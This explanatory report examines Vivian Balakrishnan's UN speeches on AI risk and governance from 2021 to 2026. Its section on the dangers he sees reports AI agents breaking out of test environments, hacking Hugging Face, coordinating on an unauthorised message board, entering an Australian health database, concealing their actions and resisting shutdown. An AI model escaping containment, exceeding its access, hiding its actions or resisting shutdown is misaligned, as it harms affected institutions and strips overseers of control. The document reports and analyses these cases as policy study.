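# Vivian Balakrishnan on AI and Digital Governance at the UN General Assembly

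## The speaker, the general debate and the speeches

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) in each of his four speeches to the United Nations (UN) General Assembly from 2023 to 2026. In the first, he asked for a global dialogue on AI. In the latest, on 26 September 2026, he suggested that governments consider a UN treaty on AI safeguards.

Balakrishnan has been Singapore's foreign minister since 2015. During parliament's debate on ministry budgets in March 2025, he told members he was addressing them as foreign minister for the tenth time (Balakrishnan, 2025). For several of those years he also ran Smart Nation, the government's programme for digital services and infrastructure, so technology policy was part of his job well before most foreign ministers took it up.

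### The general debate

The UN has 193 member states, each with one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's session opens every September with the general debate, at which world leaders set out their positions and priorities, according to UNGA Guide's *UNGA81 High-Level Week / General Debate*. Speakers read prepared texts one after another rather than debating, and no vote follows. The 2025 general debate lasted six days. Speakers from 189 member states took part, including 83 heads of state, 41 heads of government and 45 ministers, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes General Debate with Calls for Accountability, Inclusion*.

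Each country's national statement gives its government's position, whoever reads it out, so the exact wording matters. In *Renewing Our Commitment to Multilateralism in an Era of Turbulence*, Balakrishnan (2025) set out the conditions on which Singapore would recognise a Palestinian state and the Israeli actions that would make it reconsider the timing, and other governments can hold Singapore to those sentences. His remarks elsewhere in New York are looser. The day before the 2026 speech, he talked for an hour with Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan traced China's drive for AI to its memory of having missed the industrial revolution. This is an experienced diplomat's reading of China and does not commit Singapore to anything.

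A national statement presents an idea to every other government at once, but it does not bind them or start a negotiation. *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a UN News report on Global Issues, explains that much of the drafting and bargaining moves from October to December to the Assembly's six Main Committees, where every member has a seat. A minister who wants a treaty still has to find states that will sponsor a text and argue for it in those committees.

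### Why Singapore invests in it

Balakrishnan (2024) told the Assembly in *Transforming the United Nations for Future Generations* that Singapore's trade is three times the size of its economy. The country therefore depends on open sea lanes and on trade rules that larger countries are better placed to change. A year earlier, in *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System*, Balakrishnan (2023) said that Singapore, a "tiny, vulnerable, open island city state", has to support the UN because a system of rules gives it the room to run its own affairs.

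Balakrishnan said that under those rules Singapore's income per head rose from US$500 in 1965 to around US$85,000 in 2025, which he credited to a hardworking population and decades of growing trade. In the same speech he complained that governments were abandoning the "most favoured nation" principle, under which a country offers all its trading partners the terms it gives the best-treated one. Without that principle, he said, trade agreements come to resemble "bilateral arm-wrestling matches", which a small state can expect to lose.

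A small state's vote counts for more in the General Assembly than in any other UN body. Gafoor (2026), in *Remarks by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor, Permanent Representative of Singapore to the UN*, pointed out that the Assembly is the only universal UN body in which no country has a veto. In the Security Council, the five permanent members each have one. Singapore has long worked to build on small states' advantage in the Assembly. In 1992 it set up the Forum of Small States (FOSS), an informal group that began with 16 members. The group had grown to 108, more than half the UN, when Balakrishnan (2021) gave these figures in the speech *Multilateral Cooperation and Managing the Global Commons*.

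Singaporean diplomats have also chaired difficult negotiations. Gafoor spent five years chairing the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), the UN negotiation on how states should behave in cyberspace. Rena Lee led the talks on a treaty to protect marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction.

The marine treaty comes up in speech after speech, and its progress gives an idea of how slowly the UN makes binding law. In September 2021, when negotiations were already well advanced, Balakrishnan was looking forward to their fourth session. Delegations adopted the text in June 2023, and that September he told the Assembly that he had just signed it. Singapore ratified it a year later. In September 2025 the treaty passed the 60 ratifications it needed, and Balakrishnan said it would enter into force on 17 January 2026, more than four years after his 2021 speech. The AI treaty that he raised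 in 2026 was only an idea at that point.

### The speeches from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 he did not mention AI, but digital technology was one of his four themes, after public health, climate change and the oceans. It took up 22 of the speech's 50 paragraphs, a larger share than in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

| Date | Title | Space for AI and digital matters |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2021 | *Multilateral Cooperation and Managing the Global Commons* | Digital technology in paragraphs 24 to 45 of 50; nothing on AI |
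| 22 September 2023 | *Building a Future-Proof United Nations and Multilateral System* | AI and digital technology in paragraphs 15 to 21 of 25, and briefly in 24 |
| 28 September 2024 | *Transforming the United Nations for Future Generations* | One paragraph of 28 on AI; three others touch on digital matters |
| 27 September 2025 | *Renewing Our Commitment to Multilateralism in an Era of Turbulence* | One paragraph of 28 on AI; one item on cybersecurity |
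| 26 September 2026 | No title in press reports | AI prominent, under the third of three priorities |

In 2021 Balakrishnan's concern was access. He said some 3.8 billion people had no digital connection and were therefore missing out on schooling, health care and other services. He asked how to stop a few from monopolising data, how to let data flow more freely between countries, and what to do about misinformation. He also listed principles for a global digital system, the first being that small states should be heard. He named three forms that international cooperation might take, without choosing one: the Global Digital Compact, a framework of norms and principles, or a new UN convention on digital transformation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed the compact, and member states adopted it three years later as a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI. Balakrishnan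 had thus raised the idea of a UN treaty on technology five years before the 2026 speech, though its purpose then was development rather than safety.

By September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's public release, AI had become the main topic in Balakrishnan's remarks on technology. He built that month's speech on three principles: states should weigh their common long-term interests, respect one another's differences, and prepare for the risks of digital technology and AI while sharing the benefits more fairly. The third principle takes up seven paragraphs and more than 500 words. Much of that passage concerns weapons and war, and its last paragraph returns to people without internet access and to Digital FOSS, a platform Singapore launched in 2022 for small states to learn from each other about technology.

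In that passage, Balakrishnan welcomed Guterres's decision to convene the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts asked to recommend how the world should govern the technology. He looked ahead to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of UN members planned for September 2024, and to the adoption of the Global Digital Compact there. He also suggested that the OEWG, which Singapore was then chairing, could offer lessons for AI.

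When Balakrishnan spoke again, the summit had just taken place, member states had adopted the Compact along with a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future, and the Advisory Body had delivered its report. He welcomed the results, but he now gave AI itself only five sentences, about 80 words, in which he asked for global guardrails and called a dialogue on governing AI "imperative". He spent little time explaining the promises and perils, since they were by then "well-known to all of us". Elsewhere, he praised the UN's progress on rules for cyberspace and announced a new round of training for FOSS members, including a course on leadership and governance in the age of AI. Most of the speech was about the war in Ukraine, the humanitarian crisis in Gaza, the law of the sea and reform of the Security Council.

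The 2025 passage was even shorter, at four sentences and about 65 words. Balakrishnan declared that the post-war order had ended, and he spent most of the speech describing the consequences, including wars and tariffs. Near the end, he cited AI as one reason the UN needs reform. He said that it could help with conflict prevention, peacekeeping and humanitarian work, and that it needed guardrails. He mentioned cybersecurity separately, among his examples of multilateral cooperation that still works. In July, the OEWG had agreed its final report by consensus and established a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity.

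Balakrishnan never explained why the word count fell from 2023 to 2025, but competition for time was probably a bigger reason than fading interest. A speech of this kind has room for only a few subjects, and in both later years a foreign minister from Singapore could hardly leave out wars and trade disputes.

AI was a large part of Balakrishnan's 2026 speech, even though the wars and the disruption of trade continued. The wording of this speech comes from press reports. He began by defending multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many states under common rules, and cited the World Food Programme, which feeds over 100 million people a year, and the common aviation standards behind 100,000 safe flights a day. He then named three priorities, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026): compliance with international law, reform of existing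 institutions, and new rules and institutions for new technologies. He placed AI under the third and called it the "most urgent frontier".

It is hard to tell how much of the 20-minute speech was about AI, because the two reports differ in emphasis. Garekar, in *The Straits Times*, made AI the main story. AsiaOne led with the case for multilateralism and came to AI after the law of the sea, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and regional trade agreements. Still, Balakrishnan clearly said more about AI than in 2025. Garekar quotes about 300 words on AI, more than four times the length of the entire AI paragraph of 2025, and they include specific proposals for the framework convention and possibly a new international institution to set technical standards.

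### AI in the debate as a whole

Other governments were also paying more attention to AI. Closing the 2026 debate on 28 September, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with only five in 2022, Global Issues reported. He said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights. The debate had 194 statements, including a few from observers, so about two in three mentioned AI.

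The count includes every delegation that mentioned AI, however briefly, so Singapore's four sentences in 2025 would count as much as its proposals in 2026. The figures are more useful for judging when Balakrishnan took up the subject. He made AI part of one of his three principles in 2023, a year after only five delegations had mentioned it, so he was fairly early among the Assembly's speakers. By 2026 mentioning AI was common, and a speaker had to say something more definite to stand out.

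Events had also given delegations more to say about AI. Days before the 2026 session opened, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). As the session began, the UN's scientific panel on AI described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself instead of only answering questions.) On 23 September, three days before Balakrishnan spoke, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the risk of people losing control of it. Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had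 got into a government database of health statistics.

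## The dangers and benefits he sees in AI

The day before his 2026 speech, Balakrishnan told an audience at the Asia Society in New York that he was not a "doomsdayer" but thought the risks of AI "very high", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). In 2023 he worried mainly about weapons that act faster than people can think. By 2026 he put loss of control first, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. He also expects AI to do a lot of good, some of it in the UN's own work.

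### War with less time to decide

In 2023, Balakrishnan argued that armed forces can deploy and trigger AI-enabled weapons almost instantly, which leaves leaders much less time to decide how to respond. He said that people often may not be "in the firing loop", though they will still be "on the firing line". In his view, this makes it more likely that a war will start by accident or that a small one will grow.

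In an interview the same day, he explained why people are left out of the decision (*Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Doorstop Interview*, Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). His example was the drone swarms in Ukraine, where a defender has to track many objects at once, work out which are dangerous and fire back faster than any person can. On this account, one side automates to keep up with the other's faster attacks, whether or not anyone wants automatic weapons for their own sake. He added that the time pressure affects presidents and prime ministers as well as commanders in the field.

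The early steps of this argument are the strongest. For decades, navies have had guns that can shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and cheap drones give armies on land the same reason to automate. The step from automatic fire to a wider war is harder to support, because a system that shoots down drones over a battlefield does not by itself shorten the time a president has to consider retaliation. Something else has to go wrong, such as the system hitting another country's airliner or leaders acting on a machine's incorrect analysis of what the enemy is doing.

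The 2023 speech left that gap open, but he came closer to filling it on 15 October 2026, at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore. He said that AI was playing a bigger part in strategic and operational decisions, including "decisions to fire or not to fire" (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). Miscalculation and escalation could then happen at machine speed. If AI advises headquarters as well as aiming the guns, the step from a local mistake to a national decision is much shorter. He offered this as a warning and did not cite a war that had escalated this way.

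Governments can also choose to slow things down. In the 2023 interview, he suggested that rival powers should share enough information to know what each other's systems are doing and what precautions each side can take. His argument is therefore about what may happen if they take no precautions.

The UN has made little progress on binding precautions. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. In the 2023 general debate, Costa Rica's foreign minister said that Costa Rica, Austria and Mexico would take the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly passed a resolution that December, but its resolutions are not binding. The day after Balakrishnan's 2026 speech, IANS reported in a headline that the United States and Russia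 had weakened UN safeguards on "killer AI".

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a first strike, so neither had much to gain from attacking. Balakrishnan told the Assembly in 2023 that this state of mutually assured destruction had restrained both sides, although there were "several close shaves", and that AI had now increased the risks of conflict "exponentially".

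He gave no figure, study or example to support that word. Taken literally, it means the risk multiplies by the same factor in each period, but nobody can measure the chance of an accidental war well enough to know that. It makes more sense as a strong way of saying "a lot".

Two years later, Balakrishnan (2025) gave the Security Council a better reason for concern in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*. He said that deterrence has for eighty years assumed a human being on the other side, with inhibitions and "an instinctive value for life". A threat of destruction works by frightening people, so it may no longer restrain the decision-maker if governments hand diplomacy and deterrence to AI systems.

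A Cold War incident gives this some support. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, but a machine set to answer every warning with a launch would have launched.

But a government that fears destruction also has a strong reason not to let a machine decide whether to launch. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In his 2026 speech, Balakrishnan asked whether the "nuclear button" should be in the hands of a human being or an AI, Garekar reported. Almost everyone would say a human being, but that doesn't settle what to do about advice from AI systems. The likelier danger is perhaps that a person still makes the decision, but in a hurry and on bad advice from an AI system.

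### AI agents, forecast and real

In the 2023 speech, Balakrishnan also said that the world was already on the verge of the next stage after ChatGPT, in which AI agents could negotiate and transact with each other and with people, who often could not tell that they were dealing with a machine. In that day's interview, he added that agents would also communicate and "mobilise", and would have access to the command prompt, through which a user gives a computer direct instructions. He said they might even improve themselves repeatedly.

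Balakrishnan follows the technology more closely than most foreign ministers. He told an audience of engineers that he is a retired eye surgeon who reprograms appliances for fun (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*).

By 2026, agents were used widely enough that the UN was investigating what they had done. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That fits his forecast of agents that communicate with each other and operate computers directly. It is weaker evidence about bargaining and trade, which he had put first in the speech, since these agents did not negotiate. His worry about telling people from machines had also shifted by 2026, when he talked at the Asia Society about convincing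 fake images and videos that leave people less sure of what they see and hear.

### What AI could do for peace

Balakrishnan gave his fullest account of AI's benefits at the Security Council's open debate on AI on 25 September 2025, two days before his general debate speech. Singapore took part as a non-member of the Council. He described AI as a powerful platform that produces many tools, for good as well as for harm, and discussed three areas of the UN's work.

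Early-warning systems could spot a crisis before it breaks out and give diplomats more time to prevent conflict. Peacekeepers could use predictions of likely trouble spots to plan patrols that better protect civilians and themselves. Aid agencies could distribute supplies better, predict where people will flee and improve medical diagnosis in war zones. Balakrishnan summarised these benefits in one sentence in the general debate.

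He did not name a system that already does any of these things, so they remain possibilities. His point about early warning also seems slightly at odds with his 2023 argument that AI leaves leaders with less time, but both can be true, since a forecast may give diplomats extra weeks before a war even if automatic weapons take away minutes once the shooting starts.

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, though, and the Security Council often fails to act even on wars everyone knows about. In the same general debate speech, Balakrishnan complained of the "cynical use of vetoes" by its permanent members. Even with better predictions, any of the five could still block a response.

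He asked the Council to use AI in its own work, let states compare their experience with AI in regular meetings, and take a broader view of what threatens peace. He made the last request because, he said, an AI-related incident could cause misunderstandings between states and then escalation. He did not rule out the Council coordinating the response. The intrusion into an Australian health database, which came to light a year later, shows how such a misunderstanding might begin, since a government that finds an unknown agent in its records may well suspect a foreign state before a company's product.

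Balakrishnan did not oppose military AI. He told the Council that national principles of responsibility, reliability, robustness and safety guide how Singapore develops, tests and deploys AI-enabled military systems. He said that AI will come into use "whether we like it or not" and that the question is how to make it serve peace.

### The three risks of 2026

In the 2026 general debate he sorted the dangers into three groups: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by rogue actors, and political, social and economic disruption. He gave much the same list at the Asia Society the day before and in Singapore three weeks later, with different examples.

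| Risk | Asia Society, 25 September | General debate, 26 September | Singapore, 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI agents | Autonomous systems | Increasingly autonomous systems |
| Misuse | Biological or chemical weapons | Biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Crime, including scams and ransomware |
| Disruption | Fake images and videos; damage to public trust and political debate | Political, social and economic disruption | Damage to economies; more inequality and division |
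| Reported by | IANS | Garekar | Chee |

His examples of misuse differ most. In New York he spoke of weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and at the cybersecurity conference he spoke of crimes that already happen every day. Grouping both as "misuse" hides how different the remedies would have to be, because a society can tolerate some fraud, but not an engineered disease, while it improves its defences.

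Other speakers at the UN shared the concern about weapons. France told the Security Council on 23 September that AI makes it easier to get knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In July, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, had said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement supports taking both loss of control and misuse seriously, but it is not an estimate of how likely either is.

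Disruption, the broadest of the three, covers fake videos, lost jobs and growing inequality, including unequal access to AI itself. According to IANS, Balakrishnan told the Asia Society that Singapore was concentrating on workers whose tasks would change, and that it was less certain whether a particular job would disappear. He also saw an opportunity for Southeast Asia, which was unlikely to build the most advanced models but could become very good at using AI in public services. These hopes help explain why he does not want to halt AI development.

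### Testing the claim about control

His strongest words on loss of control also came at the Asia Society, where he called it "a very real risk" and said that anyone who claims "absolute control of the kill switch", even the AI's creator, "is fooling you". The remark about the kill switch is easier to defend, because it means only that nobody can promise to stop an AI system every time. In its July report, the UN panel had similarly found no scientific guarantee that agents would follow their instructions, and said that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

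Whether the risk is "very real" depends on how one interprets the incidents of 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the Hugging Face breach in a brief released on 21 September, five days before Balakrishnan's speech. Bengio explained that researchers had long said loss of control needs three conditions: an AI system with a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it to do so. All three had come together outside a laboratory, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

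The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. People halted the agents in this case, but the panel warned that this did not guarantee they could halt more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

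Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel drew the wrong lesson from the breach, which they see as mainly a failure of corporate oversight. In their view, talk of "loss of control" makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from corporate liability, a remedy that already exists. Guterres made a related point when he opened the 2026 general debate, saying that the central threat was the lack of accountability and oversight around powerful AI rather than the technology itself (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*).

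The objection has merit, since better security might well have kept the agents inside their test, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to provide it. But weak security only explains how the agents got out, not why they were organising on an unauthorised message board. Liability also works best when someone can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay, which may not be true of the worst accidents. The incidents therefore support Balakrishnan's claim that loss of control is a real risk. They are much weaker evidence that people would be unable to regain control, since in the best-documented case they did.

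Members of the same UN panel also worried about exaggeration. At an event on 21 September, a reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said the people building AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Joelle Barral, a panel member from Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or "doesn't really matter". Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, about which experts still disagree.

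By Bengio's test, Balakrishnan's kill-switch remark is close to what scientists know, since he denied only that anyone has complete control. His description of the risks as "very high" is more open to dispute, and he put no number on them. His language was still far from the kind Barral and Ressa were criticising.

### From weapons to loss of control

In 2023 Balakrishnan quoted Guterres's warning that generative AI might lead into "more danger than we can control" and applied it to "the theatre of war and peace". He did not name loss of control as a separate danger. Others in that year's debate went further. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that self-taught machines might one day control humans. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted a statement by AI developers and academics that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Balakrishnan did not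 mention extinction in 2023, or in the passages of his 2026 speech that Garekar quotes.

Loss of control is a different kind of danger from the one in his 2023 argument. There, governments deliberately give up the firing decision because they fear being too slow, and they could in principle agree to keep it. Loss of control means that a system does something nobody authorised. It can start in a company's test with no army involved, as it did at OpenAI, so an agreement among armed forces would not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face.

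## Why he wants every state to have a say

Australia had no part in designing or testing the OpenAI agent that got into its health statistics. Most governments are in a similar position, since companies in a few countries build frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and people everywhere live with the results. Balakrishnan wants all states to help write the rules at the UN. He has made his case in parts across the four speeches and in remarks around the same time.

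### The small-state argument

Balakrishnan's argument starts from the premise that a big country can protect its interests by pressuring others or, ultimately, by fighting. Singapore cannot, so it needs other countries to follow rules. In 2024 he told the Assembly that multilateralism and international law are "an existential necessity" for small states. He was talking about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and warned that the world would become very dangerous if the idea that "might is right" prevailed.

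By 2025 he thought the rules had lost their guarantors. Balakrishnan said the victors of the Second World War had built and underwritten a system that protected countries of every size because it served their own interests, but had since become more "transactional" and less willing to provide public goods. Speaking to Singaporean journalists the next morning, Balakrishnan (2025) said in *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Wrap Up Interview* that the "Underwriter-in-Chief", by which he clearly meant the United States, had worried about other countries free riding. He added that "AI gone wrong", like climate change and pandemics, would hurt small states more than large ones.

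He didn't explain why. A small country has fewer specialists to deal with a failure and less influence over the foreign company that caused it. But size is only part of the reason, since a rich small state with a capable government may well cope better than a large poor one.

AI's effects also cross borders. At a September 2023 event on AI and development, Balakrishnan called AI's opportunities and risks "issues without a passport" that affect societies unevenly (*Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Remarks at the 78th UNGA*, 2023). Garekar reported that in 2026 he compared the rules he wants to traffic lights, which people understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore.

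In the 2023 general debate, Balakrishnan said that no superpower, or even bloc of countries, could overcome the world's "planetary crises" alone. He was speaking of crises in general and did not explicitly connect the point to AI, which he raised ten paragraphs later. He also said that rivalry was undoing what countries had gained by "competing and contributing to a common global technology stack", meaning the shared technology on which everyone builds. He warned against zero-sum competition and gave technology standards as an example. If the stack split into American and Chinese versions, a small country might have to choose one and accept rules it had no part in writing.

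Balakrishnan's argument is weakest where it moves from shared risks to universal rule-making. Only a few countries are home to companies that build frontier AI. If those countries agreed on tests and limits, everyone else would be safer without taking part in the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear missiles in much the same way.

Balakrishnan said in 2026 that any durable approach must give all states a meaningful stake. This view has some merit because people can misuse AI from almost anywhere, so the police and regulators of many countries have to cooperate, and they are more likely to do so under rules their governments helped write. Two great powers negotiating alone would also probably care most about the dangers they pose to each other.

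In 2026 he said explicitly that states with the "most advanced models, the deepest pockets or the largest set of armaments" should not be the only ones with a stake. Before that, he had mostly implied the contrast with rules set by the strongest AI powers. In 2023 he asked for an "inclusive global dialogue" that would start at the UN, in 2024 he called for institutions that better represent small states and developing countries, and in 2025 he asked for "inclusive multilateral engagement" on AI.

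"Meaningful stake" could mean a vote on the rules, a place in the discussion or a share of the benefits. A vote would favour small states like his, because they are a large majority of UN members, as Gafoor (2026) pointed out in *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor, Permanent Representative to the UN*.

### Access to the technology

A seat at the talks is less useful to a country that cannot use AI or judge whether it is safe, and Balakrishnan has long discussed representation and capacity together. In 2023 he reminded the Assembly that more than two billion people still had no internet access. The number had changed little by November 2025, when the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, put it at 2.2 billion.

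Beyond basic internet access, regions also differ in 5G coverage and data-centre investment. At a meeting that the United Nations transcribed, one speaker said that 5G networks covered 70% of people in Asia-Pacific in 2025 but only 12% in Africa, and that Africa attracted 3% of the world's data-centre investment in 2024. The speaker warned that rules written as if every country had advanced networks, computing power and specialist regulators would reproduce this inequality.

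Singapore mostly contributes training, through the Digital FOSS platform and "FOSS for Good", the courses for small states that Balakrishnan announced in 2024. This training can help an official interpret a safety test or question a supplier, which makes taking part in the talks more useful, but it does not pay for cables or computing power.

Balakrishnan spoke longest about AI and development at the September 2023 event, which Singapore held with the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Morocco and Spain. He argued that countries learn AI by using it, if necessary in "sandboxes", or controlled trials, where mistakes do little damage. Singapore's civil service was using large language models, its eye doctors were predicting diseases elsewhere in the body from photographs of the retina, and its fish farms were using AI to improve their yields.

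All of this costs far less than building a frontier model, which supports his view that a country can gain a lot from AI that others invented. But Singapore began with money, good connections and a skilled civil service. A government whose citizens are mostly offline can't copy the eye clinic just by training its officials.

He also said at that event that it was no longer enough for big technology companies to say "trust us", and that regulation was now necessary. The United States co-hosted the event, and its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, also spoke. Three years later, an American president rejected global control of AI in a speech to the Assembly.

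### Three routes to rules

In autumn 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, governments were pursuing rules for AI through UN processes open to all, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and coalitions of like-minded states. Singapore backed all three, although only the UN gives every state a say.

The UN includes every state but has produced few obligations on AI. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that governments and others could discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Its mandate does not extend to negotiating a treaty. Opening the 2026 general debate, Guterres called for work towards a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General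 Assembly* (2026). The framework would go beyond dialogue if governments took it up.

The US-China arrangement has the opposite strengths. It came out of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington that week, and it involves the two countries with the most advanced models. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Judging by the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American and Chinese texts are almost the same, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one has "AI".

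Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, as of 17 November, the promised talks had not yet taken place and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

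At the Asia Society on 25 September, hours before the White House published the terms, Balakrishnan was asked about the talks. He acknowledged the concern that the guardrails were thin, but said "You need to start somewhere" and that he was glad the discussion was happening, IANS reported. This fits his wider argument, since small states also suffer if the superpowers misread an AI incident. Yet neither government has promised to warn anyone else. If an American company's agent turned up in a third country's records, as one did in Australia's, the channel would give that country no right to be told.

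A coalition led by Finland and Norway published a declaration on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, contains the text and lists the first signatories. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed it alongside the president of the European Commission and leaders from 19 other countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China were not among the first signatories, nor were Britain and France, which both have serious AI companies or research centres.

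The declaration is worded more carefully than Garekar's description of it as a call for binding government oversight. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability. They also ask for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which is close to Balakrishnan's view of inclusion.

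The group met again online on 28 October, by which time 22 countries and the Commission had signed. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong proposed a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what to share, then test a secure way to exchange the information before considering anything wider. He suggested that small groups of countries from different regions take the lead.

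Wong's approach is more modest than a universal treaty and easier to begin. Wong said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier AI models now comes from their developers, while governments and businesses that use the models also run into failures. The approach therefore lets countries that don't build these models contribute, for example by reporting what went wrong in their hospitals or banks.

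### The American and Chinese positions

Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua reported. He promised to encourage the technology rather than restrain it, but said his government would watch it closely and try to keep the US lead safely and responsibly. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

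The objection is partly about growth. In June, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said that governments should look at AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He proposed partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework. Balakrishnan's answer is that rules "do not stop us or slow us down" but give people the confidence to move faster, just as good brakes let a driver use a powerful engine.

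That is true of some rules. People fly because they trust aviation standards. But he also wants rigorous testing before deployment and clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and those will sometimes delay a product or keep it off the market. He would be more convincing if he said the delay is worth it.

The American objection is also about authority, and Balakrishnan's reply to it is weaker. The Assembly appeals to Singapore because each state has one vote. For the same reason, an American government may not want the Assembly deciding what American companies can build. Consensus would ease that worry, since no country could be outvoted, and Balakrishnan pointed out in 2025 that the UN's cybersecurity talks had reached consensus with the United States, Russia and China all taking part. But consensus would also let any of the three block a rule it dislikes.

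China's government is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi also said during the Washington summit that AI must develop under human control. China's stated position is much closer to Balakrishnan's than Trump's is.

But China has also promoted a body of its own. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China says will promote international cooperation and global governance. The founders included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). WAICO is a treaty organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Stan's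 *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). One of its purposes is to support AI training in poorer countries, and academics disagree about how far that would extend China's influence, according to Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*.

China invited Singapore to take part. The invitation was awkward because Singapore already belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains. In August the US government was preparing a letter to tell members that signing up was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", according to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Members that joined the Chinese organisation risked exclusion from Pax Silica.

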